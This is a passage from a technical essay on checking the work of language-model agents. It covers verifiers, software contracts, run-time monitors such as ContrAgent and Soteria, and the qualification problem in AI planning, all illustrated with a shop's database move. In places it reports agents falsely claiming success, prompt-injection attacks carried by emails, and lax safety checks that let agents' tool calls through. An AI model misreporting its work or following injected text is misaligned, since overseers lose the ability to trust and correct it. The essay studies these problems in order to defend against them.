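Aghzal and colleagues tested web agents that use a language model to check each expected effect. After the agent has worked on a subgoal, the model receives the current page's text and the action history, and outputs yes or no with a short explanation. In one example, the agent tried three times to select the Great Escape theme park on an operator's website and failed each time. The model output no, with an explanation that cited the failed attempts. Repeated failures like this trigger a new plan, and one round of replanning raised success rates substantially.

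Aghzal, Stein and Yao compared 50 of the checker's verdicts with their own and agreed with 41 (82%). They don't say how many of the other nine were missed failures and how many were false alarms. A missed failure leaves the agent building on a step that didn't work, while a false alarm may lead it to repeat a step that did, which is harmless for a search but not for a payment.

What an agent does after a failed check also matters. In *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour et al., 2026), a language model derives constraints from the task before the plan starts, and other language-model calls test each step's output against the relevant ones. A failed step runs again with a log of the earlier errors. After a set number of failures, the system accepts an ordinary answer from the language model to finish the plan. That is reasonable for the planning puzzles and science questions it was tested on,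 where the worst outcome is a wrong answer. An agent that handled the shop's move this way could go on to the switch even though the record count had failed several times.

EMPIRIC (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot agent built on the language model Claude Opus 5, stops instead. The agent writes its own tests as short Python programs and attaches them to each skill in a plan as expected outcomes. If the robot lifts one of two blocks it has glued together, the test might be that the blocks are still attached. Because the readings are noisy, the agent considers a range of possible positions for the blocks and counts the outcome as missing if it holds in fewer than half of them. By default, a missing outcome halts the sequence and returns control to the agent.

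This resembles PLANEX, except that PLANEX could not correct a wrong description of an action's effects. Fikes's guarantee assumed that those descriptions were correct. EMPIRIC's agent maintains a simulator of the objects around it, partly in code that it wrote, and can rewrite that code when a prediction fails. For example, if the glued blocks separate, it may conclude that the glue needs longer to cure.

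EMPIRIC completed all 25 of its simulated runs, while three simpler agents completed 14 to 16 each. The experiments can't show how much the outcome checks contributed, because none of the comparisons removed only those checks. EMPIRIC's median run took 107 minutes, compared with 64 for the simplest agent.

In one of the five test environments, the robot has to release balloons so that a box floats at the right height. A released balloon can burst on the ceiling, so a check after the release comes too late. EMPIRIC solved all five runs by simulating each release beforehand and allowing for errors in its earlier predictions. A version that ignored uncertainty solved three. In one of its failures, it relied on a prediction that the balloons would stop 15 millimetres below the ceiling, even though an earlier overshoot had been larger than that.

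### How many failures do the checks catch?

Few studies report both the failures that a check catches and the successes that it wrongly rejects. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports both for a verifier that accepts or rejects an agent's finished work on customer-service tasks. *VeriCUA* (2026) reports both for checks on agents that operate a computer or phone through its screen. It compares a vision-language judge (a model that reads both images and text) with its own system, which inspects the application before deciding what to test.

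| Check | Tasks | Failed runs it caught | Successful runs it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* | Retail | 61% (83 of 137) | 17% (16 of 92) |
| The same verifier | Airline (small pilot) | 61% (25 of 41) | 41% (7 of 17) |
| Vision-language judge in *VeriCUA* | Phone | 85% | 30% |
| The same judge | Desktop computer | 72% | 25% |
| The same judge | Scientific software | 75% | 40% |
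| *VeriCUA*'s own system | Phone | 92% | 12% |
| The same system | Desktop computer | 86% | 29% |

For the last two rows, the system reached no verdict on about a fifth of the runs, and these runs seem to count as rejections.

The retail verifier reduced failures that passed as successes from 58% to 21% of all runs. The share of correct runs hardly changed (38% without it and 40% with it). A person or another program still has to deal with the rejected work.

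False alarms matter more as agents improve. In the retail test most runs failed, so 83 of the 99 rejections were correct. If the agent failed only one run in ten and the verifier kept the same error rates, 1,000 runs would produce about 61 correct rejections and 157 false ones. A person who has to investigate every rejection may soon stop doing so. *E-valuator* (2025) notes that most verifiers' scores come with no guarantee about such errors, and offers a statistical method for keeping the false-alarm rate below a chosen level.

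Language-model judges make mistakes partly because they rely on what the agent says about its own work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success when the state of the system shows otherwise, which happened at rates from 13% to 89% depending on the model. On one of its two benchmarks, agents sounded confident whether or not their actions had worked, and the judges treated that confidence as evidence of success. Simple statistical classifiers found four to eight times as many of these false successes as the best judge, for the same amount of human review.

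Programs that check an agent's work by reading the application's data directly do better than a language model that relies on screenshots and the agent's log, since a screenshot can look right when the saved file is wrong. In *OpenComputer* (2026), such programs agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, while the language model agreed on 95.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that, in general, a judge adds most when it reads evidence the agent didn't use. If the judge and the agent rely on the same outdated document, they will agree and both be wrong. Using a different model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. This would explain why the critic that read the agent's own history achieved so little. For the shop, a reviewer that reads the agent's report of the move is a weak check. A much stronger one would look up fifty customers from the old database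 in the new one, and would find the postcodes in the telephone column.

That reviewer needs read access to both databases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that benchmarks check results with privileges that real deployments may lack, so the good results for programs that read the data directly may not hold in deployment. The owner would have to add the reviewer's access to the permission list.

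The time and compute a check takes depend mostly on whether it needs a language model. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) puts the time for a check in ordinary code at microseconds, and for a language model's judgement at seconds, plus the tokens. Its example is a rule that a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. Code that only looks for the mention of a conflict will pass every disclosure that mentions one, even if no one has assessed whether the conflict is material.

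Most of the checks the shop needs take little computing time. A program can compare all 48,200 records field by field while the old database is still frozen. A language model checking them one at a time, at two seconds each, would need almost 27 hours, and the agent has a budget of 40 minutes.

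## What do software contracts add?

Comparing 48,200 records field by field would show the shop's owner that the new database is wrong, but not whether the agent or the loading program should have prevented the error. Software engineers assign that responsibility in advance with a contract, a checkable statement of what a component requires from its surroundings and what it guarantees in return.

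Contracts grew out of a logic for reasoning about programs that Tony Hoare published in 1969. Its basic statement, the Hoare triple {P} C {Q}, means that if condition P holds before command C runs, and C finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards. For example, {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} is true, and one can prove this from the meaning of the command without running it. Triples can also be combined. If {P} C {R} and {R} D {Q} are both true, so is {P} C; D {Q}, which is much the same reasoning as in Fikes's guarantee for kernels. Because a triple only promises Q if C finishes, a loading program that hangs forever satisfies every triple, so the shop also needs a time limit.

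Bertrand Meyer turned the triple into a division of responsibility between programmers, called it design by contract, and built it into his programming language, Eiffel. *Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012), which Meyer co-wrote, sets out the rules. Whoever calls a routine (a named piece of code) is responsible for its preconditions, and the routine is responsible for its postconditions. An invariant is a condition on stored data that must hold once the data exist and before and after every outside call, though a routine may break it briefly while running. All these clauses are ordinary true-or-false expressions, so a computer can check them during a run, and the clause that fails shows whose code is wrong.

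A contract for loading the customer records might look like this:

| Clause | Condition | At fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The export file exists and holds 48,200 records | The agent, which called the loading program |
| Precondition | The new database is reachable and empty, with enough disk space | The agent |
| Postcondition | The new database holds exactly the records in the file, with every field unchanged | The loading program |
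| Invariant | No two records in the new database share a customer number | The loading program, if the condition held before the call |

Suppose 300 records are missing after the load. If they were already missing from the export file, the agent should not have called the loading program. If the file was complete, the loading program has a bug. A kernel would show only that the plan can't continue from this point.

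The second row is a little harsh on the agent. If the network fails just after the agent tests the connection, the agent has broken a precondition without doing anything wrong.

### The Ariane 5 failure

The best-known argument for contracts concerns the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Media reports put the cost at half a billion dollars. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the failure to software reused from Ariane 4.

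The software aligned the guidance system before launch. It served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds, as it had on Ariane 4. During that time it converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the guidance computer shut down. The backup ran identical software and had failed in the same way a twentieth of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read the guidance computer's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

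The engineers had known that such conversions could fail. They identified seven variables at risk but protected only four, to save computing capacity. They believed that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true for Ariane 4. But the source code contained no justification for the decision, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance system's specification. The Inquiry Board concluded that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review", and that a "declaration of limitation" would have revealed the mismatch.

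Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called this a "reuse specification error". They argued that the conversion routine should have had a precondition in the code, horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias. A check during testing might have caught the error, but the engineers would probably have switched it off in flight to save computing time. They relied mainly on review, arguing that a competent team would have checked every call against the precondition and noticed that Ariane 5's did not meet it. They answered "probably yes" to the question of whether contracts would have prevented the crash.

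Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, disagreed with nearly every step of Jézéquel and Meyer's argument. Garlington argued that the engineers considered an overflow so improbable that they might never have written the precondition. The precondition that Jézéquel and Meyer proposed was wrong, because its input was already an integer, whereas the failure happened while the software was converting a floating-point number into one. It also accepted every negative number, including those too low for 16 bits. Reviewers without the trajectory data could not have checked the call. A test of the whole system on the real trajectory would have exposed the fault without any contracts. Jézéquel replied that his and Meyer's article had been "much less ambitious" than Garlington supposed.

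Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld (1998) rejected Jézéquel and Meyer's argument but accepted much of their conclusion. He classed the accident as a requirements error, which annotating individual routines would not obviously fix. He still thought that programmers should write down the range of values a routine assumes, and that safety examiners should read it.

This seems fair. A precondition would have put the assumption where people reusing the code could find it, but somebody who knew the trajectory would still have had to check the assumption against it. Similarly, a precondition in a loading program that all addresses are British would help the shop only if the agent or the owner knew about the customer in Lyon.

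### How often do programmers write contracts?

Most programmers don't write contracts. Estler and colleagues studied 21 open-source Eiffel, C# and Java projects that use them, and in most of these projects found contracts on more than a third of routines and classes. But of 44 Java projects that officially used a contract language, only six had contracts on at least 5% of their elements and enough revisions to study. Programmers changed existing contracts much less often than the code those contracts described.

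Assertions are more common. An assertion is a single condition that a program checks at one point while it runs. It can express a precondition or postcondition, but it doesn't have to. *Assert Use in GitHub Projects* (Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues, 2015) found more than a handful of assertions in 69 of the 100 most popular C and C++ projects on GitHub, but only 4.6% of the methods (routines) in those 69 projects contained any. *Revisiting assert use in GitHub projects* (Kochhar and Lo, 2017) examined 185 Java projects and found assertions in about 1.5% of methods.

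Both studies found slightly fewer defects in methods with assertions. After adjusting for the number of lines changed and the number of developers, Kochhar and Lo put the reduction at 3.2% for the first assertion in a method and 1.3% for each further one. But the people who added assertions also tended to have more experience with the method and to have written more of it, which could easily explain such a small difference.

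Experiments with planted faults show larger effects. Casalnuovo and colleagues describe one in which Java's built-in checks found 11% of the faults, and assertions then found 53% of those the built-in checks missed. Another experiment found that the quality of assertions mattered more than their number. Quality may also explain why the effect in ordinary projects is so small, since a study of 90 C# projects found that most of the contracts developers wrote only checked that a value wasn't missing.

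### Can an agent keep a contract?

With ordinary code, a programmer can prove a postcondition, or at least test it thoroughly, and others can then rely on it without checking again. They can't rely on a language model's output in the same way, because it varies from run to run, text in the input can steer it, and the model's behaviour may change when the provider releases a new version. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* that the postcondition of a model call "holds only where the program checks it".

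One response is to replace strict compliance with a weaker, probabilistic condition. Bhardwaj's framework Agent Behavioral Contracts gives an agent preconditions, hard and soft invariants, governance policies and ways to recover. Roughly, the framework requires the agent to keep the hard invariants with probability at least p and, if it departs from the soft invariants by more than δ, to recover within k steps. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) extends the framework to groups of agents.

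That suits the tone of a thousand customer emails better than a database switch the agent makes once. Such promises also weaken when combined. If ten steps each succeed with probability 0.95 and their failures are independent, all ten succeed with probability 0.60. Without independence, that probability could be anywhere between 0.50 and 0.95, so *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* sets out to measure how failures depend on each other.

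In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) proposes accepting any of a set of outcomes and testing the agent many times on each scenario. The verdict can be "pass", "fail" or "indeterminate", and for safety rules "indeterminate" counts as a failure. Song also distinguishes missing evidence from a negative finding. If the shop's agent checks which accounts can write to the old database and the query times out, it must not conclude that there are none. Song's proposals are sensible, but no controlled experiment has tested them. Other contracts cover resources, such as the limits on spending and time in *Agent Contracts* (2026).

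The analogy with software works better when the agent is the caller. Its tools are mostly ordinary programs whose preconditions people can write down, and software placed between the agent and a tool can refuse any call that violates a precondition. Nobody then needs to predict the agent's behaviour, as long as someone other than the agent wrote the contract.

### Assumptions, guarantees and unfinished runs

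A precondition applies when a call begins. The shop also assumes that nobody will change the old database for 40 minutes, which depends on other people. Assume-guarantee contracts cover such cases by pairing an assumption A about the component's environment with a guarantee G about the component, both of which can describe a whole run. A component satisfies the contract if, in every possible run, G holds or A fails. So if a customer edits an address during the move, the agent hasn't violated its contract, even if the two databases end up different.

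Suppose the shop's guarantee is that the agent never switches the application before a successful record count and always reports to the owner after the switch. If the agent switches without a successful count, it can't repair the breach later. But just after a proper switch, it hasn't sent the report and still can, so a monitor that could only output "kept" or "broken" would be wrong with either output.

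Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, therefore use three verdicts in ContrAgent, their system for monitoring an agent's tool calls:

| Verdict | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| IDLE | The surroundings have broken the assumption for good | A customer has edited an address in the old database |
| ACTIVE | Nothing has failed for good, but a duty may be outstanding | The agent has switched properly and not yet reported |
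| FAIL | The agent has broken the guarantee for good, and the assumption has not failed | The agent has switched without counting |

At the end of a session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any outstanding duty. If the agent still doesn't do it, ACTIVE becomes FAIL.

The rules are formulas in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They combine simple tests of things like which tool the agent is calling, with what arguments, and how many times it has done so. A language model can draft the formulas from a policy document, and people review a plain-language translation of them. Checking the agent's calls against the formulas doesn't use a language model. For example, if a contract requires prior approval for refunds and limits them to $42, ContrAgent blocks a call to refund $50 even if the agent has approval, and returns the reason.

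Xiao and colleagues tested this on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in which written procedures permit some requests and forbid others. They used 40 tasks in each of seven domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedures given | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
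| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

With a weaker model, the prompt fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent stayed at 98%. However, the researchers compiled the contracts from the benchmark's own procedures, which were already precise. Most businesses would have to write such procedures first.

Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks in which hidden text in emails and search results is meant to misdirect an agent. ContrAgent reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, using the benchmark's own information on which targets were legitimate for each task. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks got the agent to give the user a false answer instead. In a test on 571 records of agent behaviour, ContrAgent flagged 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97%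 of its flags were correct. Catching the unsafe records it missed required judging what they meant.

Contracts can also change what counts as success. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome four times out of four on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. If a run must also obey every contract to count as a success, that figure falls to 0% in every domain. Much of the drop comes from a rule against messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Breaking this rule is fairly harmless, and 97% to 99% of the successful runs did so.

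### Verifying the plan first

Blocking a bad call can leave an agent stuck. On SOPBench's healthcare tasks, ContrAgent's success rate was seven points below the unguarded agent's because the guarded agent didn't try again after a block. With *Soteria*, a blocked agent can return to the plan that the system verified before the run.

A language model writes the plan as a short program with branches. *Soteria* collects what must be true at each point, using the postconditions of earlier tools and the conditions for taking each branch. A program called Dafny then tries to prove, for every call, that

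Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P<sub>a</sub>,

where Σ(s) is what is known at point s, g is the condition for taking this branch, and P<sub>a</sub> is the precondition of tool a. STRIPS proved its steps in much the same way. Dafny also checks that the plan can't get stuck and that every path obeys the policy. In one example, a plan to cancel a booking checks how old the booking is but not whether the passenger has already flown, so *Soteria* rejects it. If no plan passes within a set number of attempts, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified one. A monitor checks every call during the run in any case.

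The researchers tested *Soteria* on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with four language models. None of its runs had a violation, while every rival system had violations in at least 7% of its runs on each benchmark. *Soteria* also usually completed more tasks than its rivals. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.4% of retail tasks without a violation, compared with 46.5% for the best alternative. But on the hardest benchmark *Soteria* completed only 9% to 19% of tasks, so most of its runs there failed without a violation. On airline tasks, it cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as an unguarded agent.

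Zero violations is less remarkable than it sounds, because the monitor blocked calls using the same rules by which the researchers counted violations. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. It is more informative to see how many violations remained on the 50 airline tasks as they added one part of the system at a time:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
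|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 |
| Verified plan | 10 | 24 |
| Verified plan built from ready-made parts | 12 | 22 |
| The same, with calls blocked at run time | 0 | 0 |

Verification alone removed few violations, probably because the agent could still depart from the plan. If the shop has to choose between verification and blocking, it should choose blocking.

*Soteria* tested Agent Behavioral Contracts as one of several competing methods. On the airline tasks, the contracts raised the share of runs without violations from 64% to 90% with GPT-5.4-mini. With the other three models, the change ranged from a six-point drop to a two-point rise. These results don't suggest that contracts with run-time checks help every model, though a competitor's set-up may not have got the best results from the framework.

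### Checks around the model's replies

An agent is also an ordinary program that calls a language model and acts on the reply. In each call the model is the supplier, the role in which the contract analogy is weakest. Weng and colleagues examined 496 places in the code of 40 popular open-source agents, including Codex and Gemini CLI, where the agent calls a model. Of the outputs they traced, 48% either determined which code ran next or were themselves run as code.

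Code shows which checks exist, but not which are missing. *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017), a retrospective on Meyer's research group, warns against inferring a routine's preconditions and postconditions from its code, since a bug could then become part of the contract. Weng and colleagues avoided this by dividing the work among separate language-model agents. One described what each call was for, leaving out the existing checks. A second, without access to the code, derived the conditions that the call needed. A third extracted the conditions that the code enforced, and a fourth compared the two lists. Three of the researchers reviewed the output of every step, in full or on a sample.

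The code failed to meet 63% of the 2,699 conditions. It enforced 39% only partly, for example on some paths but not others, and 15% not at all. Another 9% conflicted with the code or had checks that were too weak or came too late. Although 82% of call sites had checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% met all their conditions. Many checks tested the form of a reply but not its meaning, and some gave approval when the check itself failed. For example, an optional safety feature in Gemini CLI asks a model whether a tool call complies with a policy, but allows the call if the reply is empty or unreadable.

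Weng and colleagues also graded how firmly the code enforced each condition. The weakest form of enforcement is a request in the prompt, which for the shop might be an instruction not to delete records. A check in code is stronger, such as a filter that rejects delete commands. The strongest form withholds the means of breaking the rule, for example by using a login that can only read. Only a quarter of the conditions that needed the strongest form had it.

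The 63% depends on a judgement about what each call needs, and other analysts might have judged somewhat differently. The researchers also found that in only 114 of the 1,697 gaps (7%) was the missing condition part of a route to harm, such as an unauthorised action. They grouped these 114 into 60 mechanisms and triggered 38 of them. One needed no attacker. In all five runs, an agent called JARVIS chose a tool that wasn't on the list it had received.

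Enforcing the missing condition in code stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases and closed the gap completely in 23. Some of the other 15 require judging meaning, which a fixed pattern can't do. The shop would have the same problem if its agent proposed to "tidy up" the old database after the switch, because a filter can detect a delete command but not whether the owner would want those records deleted.

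## Why can no list of assumptions be complete?

A contract covers only the conditions someone wrote down. Weng and colleagues used an agent to look for missing conditions, but it may have overlooked some too. The AI researcher John McCarthy argued that every such list of conditions has gaps.

In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy described a difficulty that arose from his earlier proposal for a program that would store its knowledge as sentences in logic and decide what to do by deduction. To deduce that a rowboat will get it across a river, the program must first establish that the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken, and that they fit each other. Adding further conditions soon makes the rule for using a rowboat too unwieldy to use, and even then "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements not yet stated." McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

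The shop's plan listed three preconditions for the loading step, but the step also needs a login that won't expire halfway through, a loading program that can handle accented letters, and a server that won't restart in the next 40 minutes. An experienced engineer could probably add many more.

Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II* (1988), described three difficulties with listing an action's conditions. There may be too many to write down, checking them all before every action may take too long, and the planner's language may be unable to express some of them. For example, an agent whose description of the shop contains only databases, files and logins can't state that the cleaner won't unplug the server. Ginsberg and Smith worked on the first two difficulties and left the third aside.

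A condition can also change after it has been checked. Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* (2001) discusses a standard example, a car that won't start because there is a potato in its tailpipe. Even if the driver inspects the tailpipe first, someone could put a potato in while the driver walks to the front door and sits down.

### Two related problems

Researchers distinguish the qualification problem from the frame problem and the ramification problem. The frame problem is how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged, and the ramification problem is how to state its indirect effects. Each of the three problems makes a different kind of annotation hard to complete. The questions in this table follow *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*.

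| Problem | Question | Annotation it limits | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | Which facts stay true when a step runs? | Assumptions that a later step relies on | The old database is still frozen after the load |
| Ramification | Which other facts must change? | Expected effects | Loading the records sends every customer a welcome message |
| Qualification | When is it reasonable to assume that the step will succeed? | Preconditions, and assumptions generally | The loading program can read every name in the file |

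STRIPS handled the frame problem by keeping every statement that an action's list of deletions didn't remove. That saves a lot of writing, because nobody has to list what the action leaves unchanged, but if the list omits a statement that the action makes false, STRIPS keeps that statement as true.

Ginsberg and Smith illustrate ramifications with a living room that has two air ducts in the floor, one of them blocked by a plant. If a robot puts the television on the other duct, the room becomes stuffy. Few people would think to list stuffiness as an effect of moving a television, and it wouldn't be one if the plant weren't on the first duct.

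Permissions and budgets suffer indirectly. An obstacle that nobody listed may take extra time to get around, or require access that nobody requested.

### Assuming that nothing is abnormal

McCarthy imagined giving someone the well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that seats two. The person suggests using a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out, and then a helicopter. After hearing the intended solution, the person objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. Most people ignore such possibilities until something suggests them, and McCarthy wanted a logic that could do the same.

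Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows after more are added. If a program has proved that a boat will work, learning about a leak can't undo the proof. McCarthy's alternative, circumscription, assumes that the only things with a given property are those that the known facts require to have it, so new facts can overturn a conclusion.

McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, applied this to a single property, "abnormal", written Ab. An action has its usual effect if its stated preconditions hold and it isn't abnormal. For the shop's loading step, the rule would be:

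export file exists ∧ new database reachable ∧ disk space free ∧ ¬Ab(load) ⇒ new database holds 48,200 records.

The program now needs a way to conclude ¬Ab(load). Consider every scenario that fits the known facts, and let Ab(M) be the set of things that are abnormal in scenario M. A scenario M is minimal if no other scenario M′ has Ab(M′) ⊊ Ab(M), so one can't remove any of M's abnormalities without adding a different one. The program concludes whatever is true in every minimal scenario.

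Suppose the three preconditions hold, and the agent then learns two more things:

| What the agent knows | Must the load be abnormal? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The three preconditions hold | No | The load will work |
| Also, accented letters in the file make the load abnormal | No, because no known fact puts an accented letter in the file | The load will work |
| Also, one customer in the file is called Hélène | Yes | The agent can no longer conclude that the load will work |

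The last row doesn't prove that the load will fail. The rule covers only normal loads, so the agent has to find out what this program does with an é.

In the middle row, if accented letters make the load abnormal and the program assumes that the load is normal, it must also conclude that the file contains no accented letters, even though it hasn't opened the file. McCarthy acknowledged this kind of "unwanted" conclusion, such as concluding that there are no ostriches if nobody has mentioned one. He also wrote that circumscription doesn't weigh evidence and suits cases where the information permits "snap decisions".

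### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested whether such logics give the expected answers, and found that their conclusions were much weaker than intended. Their example became known as the Yale shooting problem, after the university where they worked. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a person who is alive at the start. *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), their later paper on it, uses four rules:

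1. The person is alive at the start.
2. Loading makes the gun loaded.
3. Shooting a loaded gun kills the person, which is an abnormality, since being alive normally persists.
4. Every fact persists through every action unless something is abnormal.

The person should die. But two scenarios are minimal:

| Scenario | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Gun still loaded | Person dead | Being alive doesn't persist through the shot |
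| Unintended | Gun somehow unloaded | Person alive | Being loaded doesn't persist through the wait |

Neither scenario's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so circumscription doesn't favor either one. It implies only that one of them happened. Hanks and McDermott found that the difficulty didn't depend on which nonmonotonic logic they used.

This failure concerns the frame problem, but Thielscher describes a matching one for qualifications, which Vladimir Lifschitz discovered in 1987. Suppose the owner freezes the old database, and a customer then tries to edit an address. Both actions normally work. If the freeze works, it blocks the edit, so the edit is abnormal. If the freeze fails for no reason, the freeze is abnormal and the edit goes through normally. Each case again has one abnormality, so the program can't conclude that freezing the database will protect the records. In Thielscher's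 example, a robot can glue a block to a table or move it, but no single action is possible in every minimal scenario, which leaves the robot "paralyzed".

### Later treatments

Thielscher's solution is to assume that abnormalities without a cause don't occur, rather than to keep the total set of abnormalities as small as possible. Freezing the database is a known cause of the blocked edit, but nothing caused the freeze to fail, so his system reaches the intended conclusion that the freeze works and the edit is blocked. He also added priorities that rank likelier explanations first after an unexpected failure. A program based on the theory has controlled robots.

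An older proposal was to prefer scenarios in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer in the shooting case because the gun stays loaded until the shot. But according to Thielscher, it fails when the agent doesn't fully know the initial state or when actions have uncertain outcomes, and both are common in practice.

Ginsberg and Smith tried to avoid listing obstacles. Their method predicts the state of the world if the action succeeded, and tests it against general constraints, such as "no two blocks can be in the same place". If the result violates a constraint that can block this action, the action fails. Suppose a rod joins blocks A and B, and a robot wants to move A to where B is now. A list of obstacles would include "B is in the way", which is wrong, because B moves with A. The list would need an exception for joined blocks, and another rule for a third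 block standing where B has to go. The same constraint covers all of these cases, and can also be used to identify the third block as the cause of the failure.

In their analysis, the number of obstacles that would otherwise have to be listed can grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. If every obstacle follows from a constraint, their method can confirm that nothing blocks an action in the time it takes to compute the action's result.

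For the shop, the constraint might be that no two records share a customer number. This constraint would catch a duplicate in the export, a record left over from a trial run and two files merged by mistake, without anyone foreseeing each one. But somebody still has to specify which constraints can block which actions. Ginsberg and Smith ask whether a potato in the tailpipe stops the engine or the engine blows it out. Similarly, a database might reject a duplicate record or overwrite the old one, and the constraint alone doesn't determine which. Some obstacles don't follow from any constraint in the system, so the designer also has to add those by hand.

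Thielscher acknowledges that his theory leaves the computing problem open. Before a standard reasoning program can assume that an action is normal, it must rule out every potential abnormality in its rules. Neither method can account for an obstacle that its language cannot express.

### Acting and reviewing

A default lets an agent act without proof, which is usually sensible because an agent that waited for proof would never act. But a reviewer wants to know that nothing important is missing from the plan, and "no known fact suggests a problem" is weak evidence of that, because it is also true when the agent never looked for problems.

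McCarthy wrote that people solving the puzzle can assume there is no bridge, because that is how puzzles work, but someone who met the six travellers at a real river should treat the absence of a bridge as a conjecture. He added that a program could carry out its plan immediately or, more cautiously, first look for facts that might require changing it.

Defaults can still help decide what goes on the list. McCarthy describes a builder who makes a bird cage without a top. The customer can refuse to pay, even if nobody mentioned that the bird could fly, because birds normally can. If the bird is a penguin, the customer should say so. By the same convention, the shop's agent can leave out "the power stays on" but should report that the loading program was written for a different kind of database. This works as long as the agent and the owner agree on what is normal, but the agent that mistook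 a live database for a test one probably saw nothing unusual to report.

How far to rely on defaults should also depend on what a mistake would cost. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose that an agent should act on its own only if

Pr(the action meets all its conditions) ≥ α(R),

where R is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as R rises. The conditions cover what the user is asking for, which evidence the agent may rely on, which methods it may use, and who has authorised it. The shop's agent could export the records on default assumptions, since a bad export file costs a few minutes, but it would need better evidence before switching the application.

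This principle seems right, though Armesto and Kolb offer it as a conceptual framework and report no experiments. It also needs a probability that is hard to estimate. McCarthy objected to using probabilities here because people normally don't consider the bridge or the sea monster, so they have no list of possibilities to assign them to. Similarly, an agent that has never considered accented letters will be too confident about the load.

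### Assumption-based planning

If a complete list is impossible, the practical question is which assumptions to put on a short one. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out a method that the research institute RAND had developed for the US Army's long-range planning. It starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

1. **Find the important assumptions.** An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plan significantly on learning that it was false. Dewar, in the 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls these assumptions "load-bearing".
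2. **Find the vulnerable ones.** An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false within the period that the plan covers.
3. **Define signposts**, events or thresholds that clearly show that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. **Define shaping actions**, which try to keep an assumption true or, if its failure would be welcome, to make it fail.
5. **Define hedging actions**, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

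Dewar's test for importance gives quite different results from a kernel. The shop's kernel includes free disk space but not the backup. If the disk turned out to be too small, though, the owner would rent more space and carry on with the same plan. The owner would stop and make a new backup if the existing one turned out to be useless. The backup is therefore load-bearing, and the disk space probably isn't.

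For the shop, the result might look like this:

| Load-bearing assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes the old database during the move | Another account obtains write access | Remove write access from all other accounts | Log any changes, to repeat them in the new database |
| The backup can restore the shop | A trial restore gives errors | Make a fresh backup just before the move | Keep the old database untouched for a month |
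| The new database can cope with a normal day's customers | Pages load slowly in a trial | Rent a larger server | Write down how to switch back |

The hedging actions help when an assumption nobody listed turns out to be false. Keeping the old database for a month protects the shop against a bad backup, but also against problems with accented letters, misplaced postcodes and other errors nobody predicted.

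Dewar and colleagues recommend finding unstated assumptions by asking, for each choice in a plan, what would have to be true for that choice to be right. The shop's agent chose to export the records to a file and load them later. That choice is right only if the records don't change in between, so a reader can infer the need for a freeze from the plan, even if the agent never mentioned it.

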